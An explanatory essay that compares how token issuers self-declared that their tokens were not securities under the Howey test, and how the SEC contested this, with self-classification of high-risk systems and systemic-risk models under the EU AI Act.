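# Self-declared regulatory status and the enforcement of AI risk categories: what the disputes over digital assets show

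## Background: two sets of legal categories and what depends on them

Many laws attach heavy duties to a category of product and let the company behind a product first decide whether it belongs to that category. Under US law, a company that sells a digital token, a tradable unit on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers), has to decide whether the token is a security, the legal class that includes shares and bonds. If its lawyers conclude that it is not, the company starts selling without filing anything with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees securities markets. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, will require a similar decision from December 2027. A vendor that wants to sell software for screening job applicants in the EU will have to decide whether the software is a "high-risk" system. If the vendor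 concludes that it is not, it records its reasons, makes an entry in an EU database and starts selling.

No official approves either conclusion beforehand. The token seller's conclusion lasts until the SEC or a buyer who has lost money goes to court, and the vendor's lasts until a supervisor asks for the written reasons and disagrees with them. Each company has a self-declared status, meaning its own conclusion that its product falls inside or outside a legal category, which stands until someone challenges it.

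### The Howey test

The Securities Act of 1933 defines a security through a long list of instruments. Most are familiar, like stocks and bonds, but the list also includes the less familiar "investment contract," which Congress left undefined. The SEC treated most of the tokens in its enforcement actions as investment contracts, so the token disputes have largely been about what that term means. The U.S. Supreme Court defined it in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946), a case about citrus groves in Florida.

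The Howey Company planted about 500 acres a year, kept half and sold the rest to the public to finance more planting. Each buyer got a deed to a strip of land. A sister company offered a second contract to tend the trees and sell the fruit. These contracts covered 85% of the acreage sold over three years. The companies regarded this as selling land with optional upkeep. They registered nothing with the SEC, which sued to stop them.

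The Court held that a scheme is an investment contract if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits to come solely from the efforts of others. The investment requirement was easily met, since buyers paid a set price per acre and few wanted to farm. Most lived outside Florida, and many heard about the groves as guests at a resort hotel that the company ran next door. The enterprise was common because buyers could do little with their land alone. An acre was a single row of 48 trees. Of 42 people who bought over a little more than two years, 31 bought less than five acres each. Their holdings averaged 1.33 acres, or about 64 trees, and were not fenced off. The companies pooled the fruit and paid each owner a share of the net profit.

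The expectation of profit came from the sales talk, which mentioned 20% for the 1943–44 season and 10% a year over ten years. As for the efforts of others, the service contract usually ran for ten years, with no right to cancel, and gave the service company full possession of the land. An owner could not even go in to market the crop without its consent. (Courts have since relaxed the word "solely", so a small contribution by the buyer does not take a scheme outside the test.)

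The two sides had stipulated most of the facts. Two lower courts treated the transactions as land sales, but the Supreme Court treated them as sales of shares in a fruit business. Justice Felix Frankfurter, in dissent, would have left the lower courts' finding alone. He quoted the trial judge's observations that every buyer had inspected the land first and that only 42 of 51 had signed up for the service. The majority held that an honest mistake about the law did not excuse the failure to register. It also gave no weight to the legal form of the papers. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief in a later case, *SEC v. Edwards*, quotes the Court's 1990 restatement of that idea, which was that Congress set out to regulate investments "by whatever name they are called."

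Frankfurter also said that if Congress had authorised the SEC to make a finding on the question, and the SEC had made one, the courts would have had to respect it unless nothing in the record supported it. In a suit like this one, a judge had to decide afresh. This difference matters for the comparison with Europe.

A company whose product is a security must register before it offers the product to anyone, unless an exemption applies. It files a statement with the SEC that describes its business, its managers, the terms of the offer and the risks, and includes audited accounts. It also gives buyers a prospectus that contains the main parts of the statement. After that, it usually has to publish regular reports. Exchanges and brokers that deal in securities must register too, so trading platforms have cared about the status of tokens as much as issuers have. A company that sells without registering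 risks a court order to stop, civil penalties and claims from buyers for their money back.

US regulators have generally treated a token that is not a security as a commodity, like wheat or gold. This gives a role to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures and other derivatives. During the big token lawsuits, the CFTC could pursue fraud and manipulation in the ordinary cash market for a commodity, but it could not require sellers to register or publish accounts. A token seller therefore faced lighter requirements if the token was a commodity rather than a security.

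### High-risk systems

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider. According to the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* page, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. In the Act, a model is a component that becomes a system when someone adds what a user needs, such as an interface.

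The European Commission's *Article 6* page describes two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. One applies to products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices. AI is high-risk under this rule if it is a safety component of such a product, or is itself the product, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the legal requirements. In July 2026 EU legislators narrowed the rule, so that AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

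A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, credit scoring and, in employment, CV-sorting software as examples. Under Article 6(3), a provider can still conclude that a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm.

The vendor of a high-risk system has considerable obligations. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* mention a risk management system, logging, data governance, human oversight, instructions for customers and registration in the EU database, and the vendor must bring the system into compliance before selling it. Systems outside the category have far fewer obligations, and an estimate from the time of the original proposal put the share of AI systems with none at all at 85%.

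Fines also depend on the category. Under *Article 99* of the Act, a provider that breaches its high-risk duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap when turnover exceeds €500 million. For smaller companies, the cap is the lower of the two figures. Giving a supervisor incorrect or misleading information is a separate offence with a lower cap, which the online guide *EU AI Act penalties enforcement* puts at €7.5 million or 1%. That cap will matter to any vendor whose written reasons omit unfavourable facts.

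Each member state has market surveillance authorities that check AI systems on its market, including systems whose providers have declared them not high-risk. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has taken over some of this work under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. It now has sole charge of systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products. It also has sole charge of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The hiring tool's vendor therefore answers to national authorities if it builds on another company's model, and to the AI Office if it trained the model itself. The AI Office can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of the vendor's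 average daily turnover for each day it defies an order.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act's other strict category covers models, regardless of use. Under the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

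A few of these models also carry systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page defines this as a risk that is specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities", significantly affects the EU market through their reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and can spread at scale. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Designation is the kind of formal decision that Frankfurter had in mind and that the SEC could not simply issue in the Howey case.

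Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the additional duties for models with systemic risk: evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity. Providers must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing a model with systemic risk.

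Only the Commission, through the AI Office, enforces these duties. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as its first choice of tool. It can also demand information, get access to a model for testing, require measures against risks, and restrict or recall the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. An honest mistake may therefore help a provider more than it helped the Howey Company, although the SEC wanted an order to stop in that case, not a fine.

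### The timetable after the AI Omnibus

Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026, four months ago. Its power to fine began on the same date, because the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page delays Article 101. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

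The high-risk rules were also due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission's FAQ gives the same dates. The Omnibus's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Until the rules apply, no provider can breach them, and nobody has yet fought a case over whether a system belongs in the high-risk category.

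The Omnibus also keeps a grace period that could matter as much as any exemption. The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A vendor that lawfully launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and leaves its design alone can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties, even if a regulator would classify it as high-risk. If the tool is meant for public authorities, the vendor has until 2 August 2030 to comply.

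### A flexible test and a fixed number

The Howey test is what lawyers call a standard, meaning that a judge weighs all the circumstances. The Court chose this deliberately, describing its definition as "a flexible rather than a static principle" that could fit the endless variety of schemes people use to raise money. A promoter cannot easily design around such a test, but nobody can be quite sure of the answer in advance. In Howey itself, two lower courts reached the opposite conclusion from the Supreme Court. Companies under a standard tend to dispute what the facts amount to, such as whether two contracts form one scheme, or whether the buyer relies on the promoter or on the market. They can also argue that enforcement is unfair because they could not reasonably have known what the law meant.

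The 10^25 FLOP threshold is a rule that developers can usually apply without a lawyer, by estimating the figure before a training run starts. Disputes are instead about which computation counts toward the total and whether the number still identifies the models that deserve concern. A developer may also simply aim to stay below it. EU legislators anticipated part of this by requiring the Commission to update the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. They also backed the rule with a standard. Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can rebut by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so a dispute about the amount of computation can easily become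 one about capabilities.

Although Annex III is a list and so looks like a rule, the hiring-tool vendor is in a position closer to the token seller's, because whether a tool is on the list depends on its intended purpose. The law firm Mayer Brown, summarising the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 in *EU AI Act News* (2026), reports two clear cases: a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk where its scores are the main input to the decision, and one that spots discriminatory wording in a job advert is not. Much recruitment software falls between the two. The vendor has one advantage over the Howey Company, whose paperwork carried no legal weight. Intended purpose means the purpose the provider gives in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so the vendor's own description is part of the legal test. But under the draft guidelines, a tool is high-risk if its provider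 markets it as broadly applicable and does not exclude the high-risk uses.

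## How token issuers declared that their tokens were not securities

US securities law has no form for declaring that a product is not a security, so token issuers that reached this conclusion decided for themselves how to announce it and how much of their reasoning to disclose. From about 2016, issuers, their lawyers and the exchanges that listed tokens developed several kinds of declaration. Some gave outsiders much more information than others, but none was binding on the SEC or the courts.

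### The "utility token" label

The simplest way for issuers to declare that their tokens were not securities was to call them "utility tokens". The name implied that people would buy the tokens to spend on a service, such as file storage or advertising space, much as they buy a gift card. Issuers were claiming that their tokens did not meet the Howey test's requirement of an expectation of profit, since someone who buys a thing to use it is not investing. In *Munchee settlement puts the utility token argument to the test*, the advocacy group Coin Center called this inference reasonable, by analogy with cases on golf club memberships, land and precious metals. It left open how useful a token had to be and how different its sale had to look from an ordinary investment.

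The label "utility token" had no legal effect of its own, because the statutory definition of a security did not mention such tokens. It was also weak in practice, because many issuers sold tokens to fund building the network the tokens would run on, and buyers could not use them until it was built.

### The SAFT

In *The SAFT Project*, a paper from the token developer Protocol Labs and the law firm Cooley, Batiz-Benet, Clayburgh and Santori (2017) conceded this weakness and proposed splitting the sale in two, using a simple agreement for future tokens (SAFT). In their example, a company raises $15 million from accredited investors, whom SEC rules treat as able to bear the risk (an income above $200,000 in each of the last two years is one way to qualify). In return, the investors get the right to receive tokens at a discount once the network works. The company treats this contract as a security,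 relies on an exemption for private offerings and files a short notice with the SEC. It then builds the network and delivers the investors' tokens. Both the investors and the company may then sell tokens to the public.

According to the paper, the SAFT itself was a security, but the finished tokens "need not be". Before launch, the price of a token depends mostly on whether the developers finish the job, while afterwards many other things affect it. For example, a token that buys a box of razor blades might lose value when beards come into fashion. The paper compared this with cases in which courts had held that buyers of silver bars and gold coins were relying on the metals market and not on the seller. Later improvements by the developers might also raise the price, but the paper argued that the "essential" work was over by then.

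They also named situations in which the argument would fail. If only clothing companies could use a token and the issuer sold it to the general public, most buyers could only be hoping to resell it. An issuer that promised too much further development would also weaken its case.

Protocol Labs had recently sold rights to its own Filecoin token only to identified, accredited investors. Coin Center approved of this caution in *The SAFT is a reasonable approach to securities law*. The Cardozo Blockchain Project, an initiative of Cardozo Law School in New York, objected that the SAFT white paper relied on a vague idea of "functionality" to decide whether a token is a security, when the answer depends on all the facts. It also thought the design could make matters worse, since the first holders would be investors who had bought at a discount and had good reason to resell quickly.

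Issuers that used a SAFT notified the SEC of the contract with investors but filed nothing about the tokens, so the tokens' status remained the issuer's own opinion. In the Telegram and Kik cases, judges later considered the sale of the contracts and the distribution of the tokens together.

### Disclaimers and legal opinions

Some issuers stated in the terms buyers had to accept that their tokens were not securities. Block.one, which raised about $4 billion in a year-long sale of its EOS token, stated in its purchase agreement that the tokens had no rights, uses or features. This was hard to reconcile with any claim of utility. Other issuers sold through a foundation and described the buyer's payment as a donation, with no promise of tokens in return. Batiz-Benet and colleagues thought these donations were very often purchases and sales in economic reality.

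An issuer could not settle a token's status by having buyers agree that it was not a security. Section 14 of the Securities Act voids any clause in which a buyer of a security gives up the Act's protection, so a buyer who had agreed to such a term could still sue on the basis that the token was a security. At most, the clause was evidence of what the buyer had expected.

A law firm's opinion was a more serious document, because it applied the Howey test to facts the client supplied. Exchanges often asked for one before they listed a token. But an opinion does not bind the SEC or a judge, and it does not excuse a failure to register, just as the Howey Company's honest mistake did not. It can help the client where state of mind matters, as with fraud or the size of a penalty, if the client is willing to disclose the advice.

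Such advice could also hurt the client. In its 2020 complaint against Ripple, the company behind the token XRP, the SEC cited legal memos from 2012. According to the complaint, the lawyers had warned that XRP was more likely to count as an investment contract if Ripple's staff promoted it as something that could rise in price.

### Shared scores and "sufficient" decentralization

Exchanges had to answer the same question for far more tokens than any one issuer did. Coinbase, the largest US exchange, offered about 55 in April 2021 and about 254 two years later. In 2019 it and other companies founded the Crypto Rating Council, which turned each element of the Howey test into factual yes-or-no questions and added up the points. A score of 1 meant that a token had few or no features of an investment contract, and a 5 meant that it strongly resembled a security. The Council said it aimed to judge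 whether a token was more or less likely to be a security, a much more modest claim than declaring that it was not one.

The journalist Kollen Post reported in *Here's how Coinbase, Kraken and others have been deciding which cryptos are securities* that the Council had scored 27 tokens before it published its method. XRP, a popular token, got a 4, which was a bad mark. This is some evidence that the scoring was more than advertising, since the Council's member companies earned money from trading tokens.

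In its 2023 complaint against Coinbase, the SEC alleged that the company, in order to grow, had listed tokens despite their high scores. It also alleged that Coinbase's listings team had told one issuer to remove "problematic statements" from its publicity, such as references to dividends and investors. Coinbase had warned its shareholders that a token's status was highly uncertain and that the SEC generally would not confirm it in advance. The SEC dropped the case in February 2025, before trial.

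The advice about publicity is harder to judge than the SEC implies in its complaint. Deleting the word "dividend" does not change how a token works, but a promoter's statements count under the Howey test. An issuer that really stops promising profits has therefore changed one of the relevant facts, at least for later buyers.

The boldest claim was that a network had become "sufficiently decentralized", a phrase from a 2018 speech by the SEC official William Hinman. Issuers argued that buyers no longer depended on the work of any identifiable group, so the token would not meet the "efforts of others" part of the test. The speech had no legal force and set no threshold for decentralization. Many issuers also still employed the main developers and held a large share of the tokens, which weakened the claim.

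### Economic reality

The Supreme Court had dealt with misleading names long before tokens existed. In *United Housing Foundation v. Forman* (1975), residents of a subsidised housing cooperative in New York had to buy "stock" to get an apartment, 18 shares per room at $25 each. They sued under the securities laws when their monthly charges rose. The Court looked at the "economic realities" and held that the shares were not securities, because they paid no dividends, residents who moved out had to offer them back at the original price, and people had bought them to get a home.

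Batiz-Benet and colleagues relied on *Forman* but misread it. They wrote that a buyer in the case almost certainly expected to resell at a higher price, and inferred that the law allows considerable profit motive. But the resale rules gave residents no such prospect. The case therefore supports the claim that a token is not a security if holders can only use it, but gives much less support if the token trades freely on exchanges.

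In *Forman*, the Court accepted that an instrument's name could sometimes matter, because a familiar word like "stock" might lead buyers to assume, with good reason, that securities law protected them. *Landreth Timber Co. v. Landreth* (1985) went further, holding that the sale of all the stock in a family sawmill was a sale of securities. The sellers had argued that it was not, because the buyer was acquiring a business to control and was not relying on anyone else's efforts. But the statute lists "stock", and these shares had the usual features of stock, such as votes and dividends, so the Court saw no need to apply the Howey test.

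Giving a product a traditional name that fits it can bring it under the securities laws, but a seller cannot avoid those laws by choosing a different name.

The SEC applied this reasoning to tokens in July 2017, in its report on The DAO, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that worked like a venture fund. Buyers paid in ether, Ethereum's currency. They voted on which projects to finance and expected a share of the returns. The SEC (2017) concluded that the tokens were securities and said that whether something was a security depended on the facts of the transaction, "regardless of the terminology or technology used". It brought no charges. Nobody had sold DAO tokens as something to consume, so believers in the utility argument could still say that the SEC had not yet addressed their kind of token. Batiz-Benet and colleagues said so that October.

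### Munchee

On 11 December 2017, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued an order against Munchee, a small Californian company with an iPhone app for reviewing restaurant meals. Munchee wanted to raise about $15 million to develop the app, so it created 500 million MUN tokens and put 225 million on sale. Diners were to earn MUN for reviews, and restaurants were to spend it on advertising.

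Munchee's token was respectable by the standards of utility tokens. Ledbetter and Dykes (2017), in *SEC eats away at Munchee "utility tokens"*, pointed out that the company's app already existed and that its white paper, the document describing the offer, was full of disclaimers and avoided the words "ICO" (initial coin offering) and "investors". The white paper also mentioned the DAO report and stated that Munchee had done a "Howey analysis", which had found no "significant risk of implicating federal securities laws", but it did not include the analysis.

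The facts that outweighed the label are in the SEC's *In the Matter of Munchee Inc* (2017), the order that settled the case:

- Nobody could buy anything with MUN at the time of the sale. Munchee planned to build the system during 2018 and 2019, with the buyers' money.
- Munchee described how it would push up the price. It might "burn" (destroy) some of the tokens that restaurants paid it, and it would pay reviewers more if they held more MUN.
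- It promised trading on at least one US exchange within 30 days of the sale, long before the tokens would have a use, and said it would trade from its own holdings to keep the market liquid.
- It advertised to people who invested in cryptocurrency, and made no particular effort to reach its own users or restaurant owners. More than 300 people helped to promote the sale, some by translating documents for countries where the app was not available.
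- On Facebook it linked to a video with the words "199% GAINS". The man in the video speculated that $1,000 could become $94,000.

The evidence on marketing seems to me the most telling, and it would have been a problem for Munchee even if its product had been finished. The SEC likewise said that a practical use at the time of the offering would not by itself have kept MUN from being a security. SEC chairman Jay Clayton made a similar point in a statement issued that day, which the law firm Loeb & Loeb summarised for its clients in *SEC Chair Issues Statement on ICOs; Enforcement Action Settled* (2017).

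SEC staff contacted Munchee on the second day of the sale. The company stopped the sale within hours and returned about $60,000 to some 40 buyers. The SEC imposed no penalty, citing this quick response. Munchee neither admitted nor denied the findings, so the order shows how the SEC read the law, not how a court would have read it.

### Futures exchanges certify their own products

The CFTC has a system in which a company's declaration does have legal force. Since 2000, a licensed futures exchange has been able to list a new contract without asking for approval. Under Regulation 40.2, the exchange files the contract's terms, the intended listing date, a certification that the contract complies with the Commodity Exchange Act, and a short explanation with the supporting documents or links to them. It also publishes the filing on its website. If the CFTC receives the filing by the opening of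 business, the contract can start trading the next business day.

The CFTC can ask for more evidence, but its power to halt a listing under this rule is narrow. Only the commissioners, not staff, can suspend the contract, and only while they pursue the exchange for a false certification or seek to change the contract's terms. Two exchanges certified bitcoin futures in this way on 1 December 2017, ten days before the Munchee order, and one of them opened trading on 10 December.

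An exchange that certifies a futures contract to the CFTC can still face objections from the SEC, which shares authority over futures on individual securities. The exchange Bitnomial certified a futures contract on XRP in August 2024, and the SEC argued that the contract was a security future and also needed SEC oversight. Bitnomial sued the SEC that October, then dropped the suit and launched the contract in March 2025.

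### Explanations under MiCA

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires paperwork that classifies the token. Its two strictly regulated classes are for tokens meant to hold a stable value. An e-money token tracks one official currency, and an asset-referenced token tracks something else, such as gold or a basket of currencies. Issuers of either need authorisation. The EU's older investment laws, rather than MiCA, cover tokens that count as financial instruments, like shares.

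Anyone offering another kind of token to the public usually has to send a white paper to a national authority at least 20 working days before publishing it, along with an explanation of why the token is not an e-money token, an asset-referenced token or excluded from MiCA. The authority does not approve either document, but it can demand changes or stop the offer. It can also ask the European supervisory authorities (the EU-level bodies for banking, securities and insurance) for an opinion on how to classify the token.

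Those bodies have written a common template for the explanation. EBA's *ESAs Guidelines on templates for explanations and opinions, and the standardised test* also provides a template for the legal opinion that must accompany an asset-referenced token's white paper and explain why the token is neither an e-money token nor outside MiCA. The standardised test applies the regulation's own definitions and exclusions, so that authorities in different countries classify the same token the same way. The guidelines apply from 12 May 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Guidelines on explanations and opinions and the standardised test for crypto assets* (2025). National authorities had to state whether they would comply, with reasons if they refused, but companies did not have to report anything.

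MiCA also defines a "utility token" as a token intended only to provide access to a good or service that its issuer supplies. If that good or service already exists, the issuer can offer the token without a white paper, unless it has announced plans to have it traded on an exchange. MUN would not have qualified for this exemption, because the goods and services it was meant to buy did not yet exist and Munchee had announced plans for exchange trading.

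### What made a declaration informative

Munchee published its conclusion but not its reasons, so nobody could check it without an investigation. A futures exchange has to attach its documents, and an issuer under MiCA has to address each of the stricter classes, so a supervisor who disagrees can identify the mistake. A declaration is also easier to check when it rests on a fact that a buyer can verify, such as whether a token can already be used to pay for storage. Whether a network is "sufficiently" decentralized is a matter of opinion, and the issuer has an interest in the answer.

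A declaration is also more useful when it is clear who is answerable for it. Munchee did not say who had done its Howey analysis, and the Crypto Rating Council issued its scores as a group. A legal opinion carried a firm's name, but the firm normally wrote it for the client alone, and token buyers never saw it. A futures exchange, by contrast, certifies its product to the agency that licenses the exchange, and that agency can bring proceedings over a false statement.

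A wrong conclusion could also be expensive for a token issuer, but the refunds it might owe did not depend on how carefully it had reached that conclusion. If the token was a security, an issuer that had written twenty pages of analysis had broken the same registration rule as one that had written none, and care could at best reduce the penalty. Issuers therefore had little to gain from writing down their doubts, which could be used against them, as Ripple's memos were.

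## How the SEC contested those labels through lawsuits instead of rules

The SEC could contradict an issuer's declaration in two ways. It could write a general rule on when a token is a security, which required publishing a draft and responding to public comments before adopting it, or it could investigate companies one at a time and take them to court. Between 2017 and 2024 it issued some guidance and proposed a few rules that touched on crypto, but it relied mainly on individual cases. Critics called this "regulation by enforcement", meaning that the SEC defined the law through lawsuits and settlements instead of general rules.

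### From the first letter to a complaint

A company usually found out that the SEC doubted its conclusion when enforcement staff asked it to provide documents voluntarily. If the staff wanted more, they obtained a formal order of investigation, which let them subpoena documents and sworn testimony. A company could refuse a subpoena and make the SEC ask a federal judge to enforce it, but few wanted to antagonise the agency that might later propose their penalty.

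SEC staff could demand most of the material behind a company's self-declared status, such as messages to investors and scoring sheets, but not confidential legal advice unless the company chose to hand it over. They did not have to say which token worried them. An investigation could last for years and end without the SEC saying whether it had accepted the company's view.

When SEC staff decided to recommend charges, they normally sent the company a Wells notice to warn it. The company could reply in writing, but the SEC could use the reply as evidence. For many companies, this was the first chance to answer a specific legal theory about their own product. Paul Atkins, who became SEC chair in April 2025, outlined reforms to this stage late that year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for Q4 2025*.

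The commissioners then voted on whether to bring the case. If they approved it, the company either settled, often through an order that the SEC itself issued, or faced a complaint in federal court.

### Why most issuers settled

Settling was often cheap, and a company that settled did not have to admit anything. Block.one paid a $24 million penalty in September 2019, about 0.6% of what it had raised from its EOS sale. Gladius Network, which reported its own unregistered sale to the SEC, paid no penalty, and neither did Munchee.

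Fighting an SEC lawsuit was slow, and it hurt the token even if the issuer had a good case. *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement*, an annual count by the consulting firm Cornerstone Research, puts the median time to resolve a crypto lawsuit at 323 days. Trading platforms acted sooner. Coinbase, for example, suspended trading in XRP in January 2021, weeks after the SEC sued Ripple and long before any judge had considered whether XRP was a security.

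The settlements did little to clarify the law. No judge tested the SEC's reasoning, the company had agreed not to contest it, and the orders did not bind anyone else. Under an SEC policy from 1972, a company that settled could not later publicly deny the allegations, so outsiders rarely heard its side. The terms also varied in ways that were hard to interpret. In November 2018 two small issuers, Airfox and Paragon, agreed to register their tokens as securities and offer buyers refunds, but Block.one did not have to do either. Its order dealt with the original sale and left open whether people trading EOS in 2019 were trading securities, which exchanges needed to know.

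### How many cases, and about what

Cornerstone Research counted 207 crypto actions from 2013 to 2024, of which 135 were lawsuits in federal court and 72 were proceedings before the SEC itself. The firm's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement Declined in First Year of Atkins Administration* adds the figures for the following year.

| Year | New SEC crypto actions | Money ordered or agreed, $ million |
|---|---|---|
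| 2013–2018 | 29 | 70 |
| 2019 | 19 | 161 |
| 2020 | 29 | 1,328 |
| 2021 | 20 | 807 |
| 2022 | 30 | 241 |
| 2023 | 47 | 248 |
| 2024 | 33 | 4,982 |
| 2025 | 13 | 142 |

The dollar total through 2024 is a poor measure of how hard the SEC was pressing. Two cases make up almost three quarters of it: Telegram ($1.24 billion in 2020) and Terraform Labs ($4.55 billion in 2024, after a jury found that the company had defrauded investors). About 86% of the money was repaid gains and interest, and 14% was civil penalties.

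Cases that alleged unregistered sales without fraud are more relevant to self-declared status, because the company may have done nothing wrong except misjudge whether its token was a security. Under Jay Clayton, chair from 2017 to 2020, these were about 23 of 70 actions, or a third. Under Gary Gensler, chair from April 2021 to January 2025, they were about 27 of 125, or 22%, and in 2024 alone they were 6 of 33, or 18%. Most of the SEC's crypto cases therefore alleged fraud, and that share rose over time.

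Those figures understate how much it mattered whether a token was a security. The SEC can only pursue fraud that involves securities, so it often had to show that a token was one in fraud cases too. Most of the famous cases, such as Kik, Telegram and Ripple, also had no fraud charges. The commissioners increasingly disagreed about the cases. They unanimously supported half of the actions under Clayton, but only 37% under Gensler.

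### Signals that companies tried to rely on

Before the SEC sued them, companies could look for its view in the 2017 DAO report and a series of less official statements. The most influential of these statements was a speech on 14 June 2018 by William Hinman, who ran the SEC division that reviews companies' filings. The speech was the source of the phrase "sufficiently decentralized". *SEC Director Hinman's Ether Comments* (Jim Hamilton's World of Securities Regulation, 2018) quotes him as saying that "current offers and sales of Ether are not securities transactions." The price of ether immediately rose about 10%.

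As the law firm Latham & Watkins explained in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Latham & Watkins Discusses SEC Official's Analysis of Digital Assets as Securities* (2018), Hinman argued that a token, like an orange tree, is not a security in itself. Whether securities law applies depends on how people sell it and what buyers reasonably expect. He relied on *Gary Plastic*, a case in which a broker had sold ordinary bank certificates of deposit and promised to maintain a market in them. The certificates were not securities, but the whole arrangement was an investment contract. By the same reasoning, a token could first be sold in a securities offering and later trade freely, once its network no longer depended on a central group.

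The law firm Proskauer called Hinman's comments "tremendously important", although they were not binding. Hinman had judged Ethereum as it stood that month, so an issuer with a different network had to guess whether the same reasoning applied. The SEC did not have to tell the issuer whether the guess was right.

In April 2019 SEC staff published a longer guide, the *Framework for "Investment Contract" Analysis of Digital Assets* (2019). It introduced the "Active Participant", a promoter or other group whose management the buyers rely on, and listed dozens of characteristics that make a token more or less like an investment contract. A token was more like one if the issuer destroyed units to support the price, if people bought far more than they could use, or if the issuer raised more money than it needed to build the network. It was less like one if buyers could spend the token immediately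 and if its price followed the price of the service.

The staff gave one full example of a token that would not be a security. An established online retailer sells its customers tokens that they can only spend in its shop or sell back to it at a discount. These tokens work like store credit, and few crypto companies were selling anything similar. No single factor was decisive, and according to a footnote, the commissioners had neither approved nor disapproved the text. The law firm Davis Polk thought the path it left open was narrow and not what much of the industry had hoped for. An issuer planning a public sale to finance a new network could still learn a good deal from the text, mostly that it should not go ahead without registering.

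For trading platforms, the main signal was Gensler's invitation to "come in and register". In May 2021 he told Congress that crypto exchanges had no regulatory framework at either the SEC or the CFTC, and that only Congress could really provide the missing investor protection. But in August he said there was "a lot of clarity" about how the law applied to digital assets. Judge Stephanos Bibas, in an opinion discussed below, cited two brokers that accepted the invitation, eToro and Cumberland, and learned after registering that the only crypto assets they could deal in were bitcoin and ether.

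### Coinbase asks for rules

In July 2022 Coinbase petitioned the SEC to write rules for digital assets. Much of the petition was about practical obstacles to registration. People use tokens to pay network fees and vote, which would be impossible if every transfer had to go through a registered broker and exchange. A decentralized network may have no company to file the required disclosures. Brokers must keep "physical possession" or control of customers' securities, and SEC staff generally did not accept that holding the cryptographic keys to a token met this requirement.

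After the SEC left its petition unanswered for nine months, Coinbase asked a federal appeals court to order the agency to respond. In June 2023, with the petition still pending, the SEC sued Coinbase, accusing it of operating as an unregistered broker, exchange and clearing agency. That December the SEC rejected the petition in a single paragraph. It said that it disagreed that the existing rules were unworkable, that it had other priorities, and that it might learn from its other crypto projects before deciding whether to change anything.

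Coinbase challenged the SEC's refusal to write rules. In *Coinbase, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025), decided on 13 January, a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit ruled that the SEC had not properly explained its decision. The court called the SEC's one sentence of disagreement "vacuous" and found no sign in it that the agency had considered Coinbase's objections. The SEC had also pointed to all 43 items on its rulemaking list without explaining why each mattered more than the rules Coinbase wanted. The court sent the matter back for a proper explanation but refused to order the SEC to write rules. It reserved that remedy for extreme cases, such as one in which an agency had delayed for almost a decade while workers were exposed to a carcinogen.

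The rest of the ruling favoured the SEC. Since a 1947 Supreme Court case, agencies have been able to choose whether to make policy through general rules or individual cases. Coinbase argued that the SEC's lawsuits had changed the law without warning. The judges answered that a company should raise this fair notice defence in the lawsuit itself, where a court can consider the particular token and charge. The defence holds that a company cannot be punished under a law whose meaning it could not reasonably have known. The judges added that staff and individual commissioners do not speak for the SEC. Coinbase could hardly claim that their statements had misled it, because it had told its own investors in February 2021 that such statements were not binding.

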